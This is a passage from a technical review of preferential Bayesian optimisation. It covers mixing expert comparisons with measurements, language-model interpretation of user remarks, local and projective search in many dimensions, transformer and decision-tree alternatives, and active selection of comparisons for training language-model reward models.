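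In the one-slider example, after a measurement of 2 at position 0.3, with noise variance 0.1, the model estimates a utility of 1.82 there and 1.10 at position 0.5. An expert then says that 0.5 is better. If √2σ = 1, the estimate at 0.5 rises to 1.67, while the estimate at 0.3 falls only to 1.79 because the measurement already constrains it. If √2σ = 0.14, as in the main tests, the expert is much more reliable, and the estimate at 0.5 rises to 2.17, making it the preferred position. The measurement also sets the zero and the unit of utility, which comparisons alone can't determine.

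The program calculates how much each possible measurement or comparison should raise the value of its final recommendation, divides this gain by the cost, and chooses the option with the highest result. It uses Wu and Gardner's formula to calculate the gain from comparisons. Suppose the best measurement should add 0.20 and costs 5, while the best comparison should add 0.06 and costs 1. The gains per unit of cost are 0.04 and 0.06, so the program asks the expert to make the comparison. If the gain from comparisons later falls to 0.03, it takes a measurement.

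Haltia and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert on four standard functions, with a budget of 150 units. Each measurement used 5 units and each comparison used 1. On the six-parameter Hartmann function, the program spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter. At the start, it improved as quickly as a search that used only comparisons. When the utility was a weighted sum of the outcomes or the single outcome itself, it matched or beat measurement-only searches by the end. With a Chebyshev utility, a measurement-only search overtook it on one of two functions.

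In the next table, the price of a measurement on the Hartmann function varies, while the price of a comparison is fixed at 1. The numbers of comparisons and measurements are calculated from the average share of the budget spent on each.

| Price of a measurement | Budget spent on comparisons | Comparisons | Measurements | Final utility (best possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5 | 146 | 0.99 |
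| 2 | 13% | 20 | 65 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 30% | 45 | 21 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 36% | 54 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 41% | 62 | 4 | 0.86 |

When each measurement used 5 units of the budget, the program did as well with 21 measurements and 45 comparisons as it did with 146 measurements that used 1 unit each. At 20 units per measurement, it could make only about four, and comparisons didn't make up for the missing measurements.

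### When the expert is wrong

The program estimates the expert's noise along with the other parameters, so it can learn to rely less on an expert who often errs at random. When Haltia and colleagues raised the noise to ten times its usual level, the share of the early budget used for comparisons fell from 95% to 31%. Moderate noise harmed the final result more than heavy noise, because under moderate noise the program kept asking the expert for answers that were no longer very useful.

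A consistent error is more dangerous than a random one. An expert might believe that an additive always strengthens an alloy when it weakens it. If the model assumes that the expert errs 30% of the time on a given pair, ten answers in the same wrong direction multiply the odds in favour of the worse alloy by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The model treats these answers as independent evidence, although they all come from one mistaken belief. Measurements can eventually correct this, but the program may have used much of its budget by then. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats such errors as noise, and their simulated expert made only random ones.

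One possible remedy is to model the disagreement between the two sources with a separate function. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) does this to tune an automated car, continuing the work on driving styles described earlier. Here, the numbers measure how closely a simulated drive resembles recordings of human drivers, and they are easy to obtain but unreliable. The passenger's comparisons take more effort to collect, because each one requires two drives, but they define what the program should maximise.

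The model that worked best in their tests sets

f(x) = s(x) + δ(x),

where s is the numerical score and δ is a correction with its own Gaussian process, which the program learns only from the passenger. Suppose the score rates style A above style B by 0.5, the difference between their corrections has a variance of 1, and √2σ = 1. If the passenger prefers B, the estimated gap changes from 0.5 in favour of A to 0.23 in favour of B. The correction also carries over to similar driving styles, so the program can learn that the score is consistently wrong in one region.

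Theiner and colleagues also tried a model that treats the score and the passenger's utility as two correlated functions and learns the correlation from the data. Its results were less consistent, probably because the correlation is hard to learn from a few comparisons. They restricted the correlation to values between 0 and 1, so the model can at best ignore the score for a passenger who prefers low-scoring options.

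Their program runs 100 simulations first and then asks only the passenger, without weighing the resources each source requires. In five trials with a simulated passenger, both models started the second phase at a level of regret that ordinary PBO needed 10 to 15 comparisons to reach, which saved 20 to 30 drives. As in the earlier study, the simulated passenger was based on recordings of a human driver, so the score was bound to be a fairly good guide to its preferences.

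### Turning remarks into comparisons

An engineer could also simply say, "The car is light enough, but I'm worried about intrusion." A single comparison can't convey this much. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use a large language model to turn such remarks into comparisons. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a batch of experiments, with as many designs as there are parameters.
2. The language model reads the results and asks the user questions, two per round in the main tests, which the user answers in free text.
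3. The language model reads all the answers so far and labels up to 64 pairs of measured outcomes with the one it thinks the user would prefer.
4. Fit the usual Gaussian process preference model to these labels, and use a form of expected improvement to choose the next batch.

The Gaussian process predicts utility directly from the design, so the outcomes don't have to be numbers. In one test, the outcomes were summaries of news articles.

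Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on 10 problems, including three versions of the car-design problems. The baselines received two noiseless comparisons or two exact utility values per round instead of remarks. LILO usually improved fastest, especially in the early rounds. The table shows the best utility found on DTLZ2, a standard test function with eight parameters and four outcomes, for three simulated users with different utility functions.

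| User's aim | Round | LILO | Two comparisons | Two exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to a target | 3 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Do well on every outcome | 3 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Reach a threshold for each outcome | 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On average over the 10 problems, one remark per round helped about as much as 8 to 16 comparisons. In runs of 16 rounds, the baselines caught up with LILO and sometimes outperformed it.

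The opening messages explain part of this lead. The user with a target began by stating the exact target values, and the user with thresholds stated every threshold, while the baselines had to infer these from their data. LILO's lead was largest for the user with a target, whose message stated the ideal outcome. An engineer with a specification could write such a message. The graphics artist could not, and is closer to the user in the comfort problems, who first said only that conditions should suit their preferences.

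A language model also played the user, so no people took part. It received a description of the true utility function, the utility of every outcome, and instructions not to reveal the formula. In the main tests, Llama 3.3 both wrote and interpreted the remarks, which probably made misunderstandings less likely than with a person. Two other models did about as well as interpreters, so the results don't depend on using the same model for both roles.

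On the DTLZ2 problems, the language model labelled 85% of pairs correctly in the first round and more than 90% later. The eight designs in the first round give 28 possible pairs, so about 4 labels would be wrong. Later, with 64 labels, at most about 6 would be wrong. The Gaussian process can average out scattered errors, but a misread remark can produce many errors in the same direction. If the language model takes "the car is light enough" to mean that weight no longer matters, it may mislabel every pair in which one car is much too heavy. The Gaussian process will then predict the wrong preference with high confidence, as it does when an expert holds a false belief.

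LILO is partly protected against this because it discards the old labels after each round and makes new ones from the whole conversation. A later remark can therefore correct an earlier misunderstanding if the user notices that something is wrong, but the user never sees the labels. Asking the user to judge a few of the same pairs directly would be an easy way to check them. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest combining remarks with structured feedback but haven't tested it.

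When the language model scored each outcome from 0 to 1 instead of comparing outcomes in pairs, the search made less progress and the model was worse at identifying the best design. The early argument for choices over ratings was about people, but it seems to hold for this language model too.

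## Many parameters: local search, projections and other models, 2020–2026

In 2007, Brochu and colleagues' search failed to find the maximum of a function with six parameters. Newer acquisition functions work better with six parameters, but the controller of a simulated walking robot can have 102. Since 2020, researchers have tried to handle more parameters by searching only near a good setting, asking users for richer answers, and replacing the Gaussian process with other models.

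### Why many parameters are hard

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* points out that D sliders with K positions each give K^(2D) possible pairs of settings. With ten positions per slider, two sliders give 10,000 pairs and six give a trillion.

A Gaussian process doesn't need an answer for every pair, because it applies each answer to similar settings. But two random settings become less similar as the number of sliders grows. With the squared-exponential kernel and a lengthscale of 0.2, the average correlation between their utilities is 0.42 with one slider, 0.18 with two and 0.006 with six.

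Each one-bit answer mainly changes the estimates near the two options shown. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) note in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* that the uncertainty stays high even there, because the program never measures the utility directly. Dividing each of six sliders into five parts gives 15,625 boxes, and 14 perfect answers would be enough to identify the right one if each ruled out half of the remaining boxes.

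In most pairs, both settings are also far from the optimum, so the user may see little difference between them. Suppose utility has one peak of height 1 in the middle of the space and falls off like the kernel above. The average utility of a setting is then 0.50 with one slider but 0.015 with six. If √2σ = 0.1, a user comparing two random settings of six sliders picks the better one at most 62% of the time on average.

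### Searching near a good setting

In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Johanna Menn, Miriam Kober and colleagues (2026) adapted three methods from ordinary Bayesian optimisation that search for improvements near the current setting rather than across the whole space.

TuRPBO confines the search to a trust region, a box around the incumbent. Every parameter runs from 0 to 1, and the box starts with sides of about 0.8. The program picks a new option inside the box by Thompson sampling, and the user compares it with the incumbent. If the new option wins, it becomes the incumbent and the box moves with it. After d wins in a row, where d is the number of parameters, the sides double. After d losses in a row, or four if d is less than four, they halve. If the sides fall below about 0.008, the program restarts elsewhere.

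With 32 parameters, halving the sides of the box divides its volume by about four billion. However, this takes a long run of losses, which a few mistakes can interrupt. If every new option is worse than the incumbent but the user wrongly prefers it 10% of the time, there is only a 3% chance that the next 32 new options all lose. Each mistake also replaces the incumbent with a worse option.

GIPBO and PrefSQP use derivatives instead. In Chu and Ghahramani's model, the mean utility at x is k*ᵀK⁻¹f̂, where only the kernel values k* depend on x. Differentiating k* once gives the gradient, which points in the direction in which estimated utility rises fastest, and differentiating it again gives the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes.

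GIPBO repeats three steps:

1. Ask d questions about settings 0.05 to 0.2 away from the current centre, chosen to reduce the uncertainty about the gradient.
2. Compute the gradient from all the answers so far.
3. Move the centre a fixed distance, measured relative to the lengthscales, in that direction.

PrefSQP compares the centre with d random settings within 0.05 of it. It then fits a quadratic using the gradient and Hessian, and picks a point on the line from the centre to the quadratic's maximum.

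In the earlier one-slider example, the user preferred position 0.3 to 0.8. The estimated slope at 0.3 is −0.21 and the second derivative is −12, so the quadratic has its maximum 0.018 to the left, at about 0.28. GIPBO would use only the direction of the slope and move at least 0.05 to the left.

Menn and colleagues warn that errors in the Laplace approximation may affect the Hessian more than the gradient. But if the approximation shrinks all the utilities by the same factor, the gradient and Hessian shrink by that factor too, so the errors cancel and the quadratic's maximum stays in the same place. This may be one reason PrefSQP works despite the approximation's poor estimates for reliable users.

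### Where local search wins and loses

Menn and colleagues tested the methods with simulated users, allowing about ten comparisons per parameter and repeating each test ten times. The noise in each utility had a standard deviation of 10% of the function's range.

They first tested the methods on random functions of 8 to 96 parameters drawn from a Gaussian process. The local methods did best when there were many parameters and the lengthscale was 0.1, so that utility changed quickly. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the derivative methods could get stuck at poor local optima and fall behind the global methods. The questions may also have been too hard to answer reliably. With a kernel variance of 1 and √2σ = 1, a user comparing two settings 0.05 apart picks the better one 64% of the time at a lengthscale of 0.1, but 53% of the time at 0.5.

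On four standard functions with 6 to 64 parameters, the local methods' advantage grew with the number of parameters. PrefSQP consistently beat GIPBO, and on the 64-parameter function it also beat TuRPBO. That function is a sum of terms that each depend on one parameter, so it is easier than one whose parameters interact.

The last test was to tune controllers for two simulated robots, Hopper with 33 parameters and Walker2D with 102. Each search started from the best controller in a random set, which had five controllers for each parameter. The table gives the score of the best controller found and the total score of all the controllers tried. Higher is better for both.

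| Method | Hopper, best | Hopper, total | Walker2D, best | Walker2D, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread points | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |
| Bemporad and Piga's method | 630 | 17,457 | 112 | −5,921 |
| qEUBO | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| Hallucination believer | 372 | 70,445 | Not run | Not run |
| PrefSQP | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| GIPBO | 489 | 90,767 | Not run | Not run |
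| GIPBO with random questions | 453 | 82,143 | 267 | 40,389 |
| TuRPBO | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |

On Walker2D, TuRPBO's best controller beat qEUBO's by about four standard errors. On Hopper, its lead over Bemporad and Piga's method was less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The differences in total score are much larger, and they matter when a bad trial can damage a machine. But a program can also raise its total by staying near a good starting point. The hallucination believer, a global method, had a high total on Hopper even though its best controller was hardly better than the best of the evenly spread points.

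Without the good starting point, the derivative methods found worse controllers than random search, and TuRPBO did no better than random search on Hopper. Local search therefore seems most useful for improving a controller that already works.

GIPBO is also slow. An answer changes the curvature of the posterior, so GIPBO has to refit the model for both possible answers to every candidate question. A run on the 32-parameter function took over four hours, compared with about nine minutes for TuRPBO or PrefSQP.

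No people took part in these tests. GIPBO's queries use settings at least 0.05 from the centre because a user may not notice smaller differences, but all of PrefSQP's queries use settings closer than that. A search with 64 parameters takes about 640 comparisons, far more than the 50 that Brochu and colleagues considered acceptable.

### Setting the best value along a line

Another approach gets more information from each answer. LineCoSpar searches along lines, but the wearers still compare single gaits. In *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Petrus Mikkola and colleagues let the user choose the best position on a line, as with Koyama and colleagues' slider. The program defines the line by picking a starting setting and a direction, which may change one parameter or several at once.

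Koyama and colleagues' model treats the chosen position as better than the two ends of the slider, while Mikkola's treats it as better than every other position. Multiplying infinitely many probabilities below 1 would give zero, so the model weights each comparison by the length of line it represents. For a line of length 1, the likelihood of choosing position α is

exp(−average over β of Φ((f(β) − f(α)) / (√2σ))),

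where β runs over all positions on the line. The average is the probability that a random position would beat the chosen one.

If every position has the same utility, the average is 0.5 and the likelihood is 0.61. If α is far better than almost every other position, the likelihood is close to 1. An answer can therefore favour a clear peak over a flat line by a factor of at most 1.65, compared with up to 2 when an ordinary comparison favours a clear preference over indifference.

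The formula gives each answer less weight than Mikkola and colleagues suggest when they describe it as equivalent to infinitely many comparisons. An answer is still useful because it provides information about the whole line at once. A mistaken answer also does limited harm, because the likelihood never falls below 0.37. But the negative log-likelihood is no longer convex, so the posterior may have more than one peak.

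On functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 parameters, all versions of the method did better than the 2017 pair model over 100 questions. Changing one parameter at a time worked best on three of the functions. On the 20-parameter function, expected improvement did best because it could choose lines in any direction.

Even random lines beat random pairs by a wide margin, which Mikkola and colleagues attribute to the richer answers. But the two methods also used different models, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the answers. The 2017 model doubles the number of inputs, so its Gaussian process had 40 inputs on the largest problem.

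### Placing a molecule on copper

Mikkola and colleagues also asked people to find the most stable position for a camphor molecule on a copper surface. Three angles and three distances describe the position. In each session, the user answered 24 questions by adjusting one of these six parameters at a time on a screen.

The participants were two materials scientists, one non-expert and a program that answered at random. After each session, a physics simulation calculated the energy of the preferred position, then moved the molecule to the nearest local minimum. Lower energy means a more stable position.

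| User | Sessions | Energy at preferred position (eV) | Energy at nearest minimum (eV) | Simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | −0.61 to −0.37 | −1.03 to −1.01 | 37 to 62 |
| Non-expert | 2 | −0.51 to −0.48 | −0.77 to −0.76 | 32 to 56 |
| Random answers | 4 | −0.61 to 2.23 | −0.96 to −0.64 | 63 to 127 |

The experts' preferred positions were no more stable than the non-expert's before the simulation adjusted them, probably because height above the surface is hard to judge by eye. But all four led to lower minima than anyone else's.

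Both experts already knew the best position, so the study shows that the method can record an expert's knowledge in 24 answers, but not that it helps an expert find an unknown solution. The ten sessions are also too few to say much about experts in general.

### A network trained to ask questions

*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the Gaussian process and the acquisition function with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network receives the comparisons so far and a set of candidate settings, and scores every possible pair.

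They trained it on simulated searches over random functions. After each question, the network received a reward equal to the highest true utility among the options shown so far. Training maximised the total reward over 64 questions, with later rewards counting slightly less. The network can therefore learn to choose questions that lead to better options later, unlike EUBO, which looks only one step ahead.

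On problems with one or two parameters, PABBO was on average 12 times as fast as the fastest Gaussian-process method, and its regret was the lowest or second lowest. It came second on a preference test for candy and third on one for sushi, although results varied widely between runs.

Pretraining took about 10 hours for one parameter, 25 for two and 29 for four, on up to five graphics processors. If a Gaussian process needs 8 seconds to choose each question, a twelvefold speed-up saves about 7 seconds per question, so it would take roughly 12,000 questions to recover 25 hours of training. This could be worthwhile for a design tool with many users, but hardly for one artist.

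PABBO also needs a separate network for each number of parameters. It did worse than most of the Gaussian-process methods on the six-parameter Hartmann function, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences from the training functions. The candidate set is another limit, since a grid of the 1,024 candidates used for Hartmann would have only about three positions per parameter. PABBO did better on a 16-parameter problem after training on data from related tasks. The simulated users never made mistakes, so these tests don't show how well PABBO works with noisy answers.

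### A decision tree the user can read

*DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, so that users can see why the program recommends an option. The tree divides the options with simple rules, such as "shininess above 0.6".

The program scores each rule and uses the one with the highest score. The score is the absolute difference between the number of comparisons in which only the winner satisfies the rule and the number in which only the loser does, divided by the total number of comparisons. Suppose the artist has answered 20 questions. Only the winner was above the shininess threshold in nine, only the loser was in three, and both surfaces were on the same side in eight. The score is (9 − 3)/20 = 0.30.

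The program chooses further rules using only the eight comparisons with both surfaces on the same side, which keeps the tree small. It then estimates one utility for each final group, or leaf, from all the comparisons between different leaves, using the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation. It uses EUBO to pick the two leaves to compare and draws a random option from each.

The tests used eight functions with two to six parameters and simulated users who made no mistakes. The tree did better than two Gaussian-process methods on three functions with many sharp peaks, but on two smooth functions it did worse than the better of those two methods. A search of 200 questions took the tree 11 to 17 seconds of computing time, compared with 96 to 436 seconds for qEUBO with the Laplace approximation and more than 1,000 seconds for the hallucination believer.

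However, the tree doesn't solve the problem of many parameters. On the Rosenbrock and Levy functions, it did worse than the Gaussian processes when there were more than about seven or eight parameters. Each rule tests only one parameter, so the tree needs many rules to follow a diagonal ridge. A Gaussian process can use the smoothness of the function instead.

On real sushi rankings, the tree predicted 89% of unseen comparisons correctly, about the same as a Gaussian process. *DT-PBO* also uses the tree to decide which of two synthetic patient messages is more urgent. A language model identified features such as chest pain, and the tree then predicted 70% of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 65% for the language model alone.

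A doctor could check whether the tree's rules make medical sense, although the full tree is so large that the paper's main diagram shows a pruned version. In the function tests, trees with four to six levels were usually enough to reach the lowest regret, but a six-level tree can have up to 64 leaves. The paper does not test whether people understand the trees.

### Reward models for language models

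Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The formula is the same as before, with the score of a response to a given prompt in place of the utility f.

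The artist needs one good surface, whereas a reward model has to score responses to prompts outside the comparison data. Training a reward model is therefore closer to learning the whole utility function, the goal of Houlsby and colleagues.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used ideas from preferential Bayesian optimisation to choose which responses to compare. They dropped the Gaussian process because its computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons and it needs far more data as the number of inputs grows.

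Instead, they trained a neural network and applied the Laplace approximation only to the roughly 512 weights in its last layer. The computation needed for this step doesn't grow with the cube of the number of comparisons. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the reward is a weighted sum of the network's features, so the model is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on those features. In the language-model test, however, training also changed about six million weights, most of which the uncertainty estimate ignores.

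The program picks one response by Thompson sampling, then uses a mixing weight α to choose a second response to compare with it. With α = 0, it chooses the response whose chance of losing the comparison is most uncertain, as in duelling Thompson sampling. With α = 1, it favours responses with high estimated rewards.

Cercola and colleagues first tested the method on the Rosenbrock function. With two parameters, its final error was 44% lower than that of a Gaussian-process method, which completed only about 850 comparisons in ten hours. With ten parameters, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000.

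Whether a Gaussian process is feasible with 50 parameters depends on the implementation. It has been called infeasible at that size, but TuRPBO, which uses one, completed about 640 comparisons with 64 parameters in under an hour. The number of comparisons is a stronger argument for a neural network, because training a reward model takes thousands.

The language-model test used Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters. Another reward model took the place of human judges. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that the trained reward model predicted correctly.

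| Training comparisons | Runs | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 63.5 |

In the smaller test, active selection improved accuracy by 1.6 to 3.6 points across the five values of α tried. The gain was smallest at α = 0.8 and showed no clear trend with α. In the larger test, the gain was up to nine points, but that test was run only once, and its baseline did slightly worse than in the smaller test despite having more data. The larger test is therefore weak evidence that α = 1 becomes best as the data grow. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether the language model gave better responses.

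Other researchers have estimated the uncertainty differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures it by the spread of scores among several small networks trained on the features of a fixed language model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead update a probability distribution over a network's parameters after each answer. They report that, on simulated control tasks, this needs fewer comparisons and less computing time than other Bayesian methods for neural networks.
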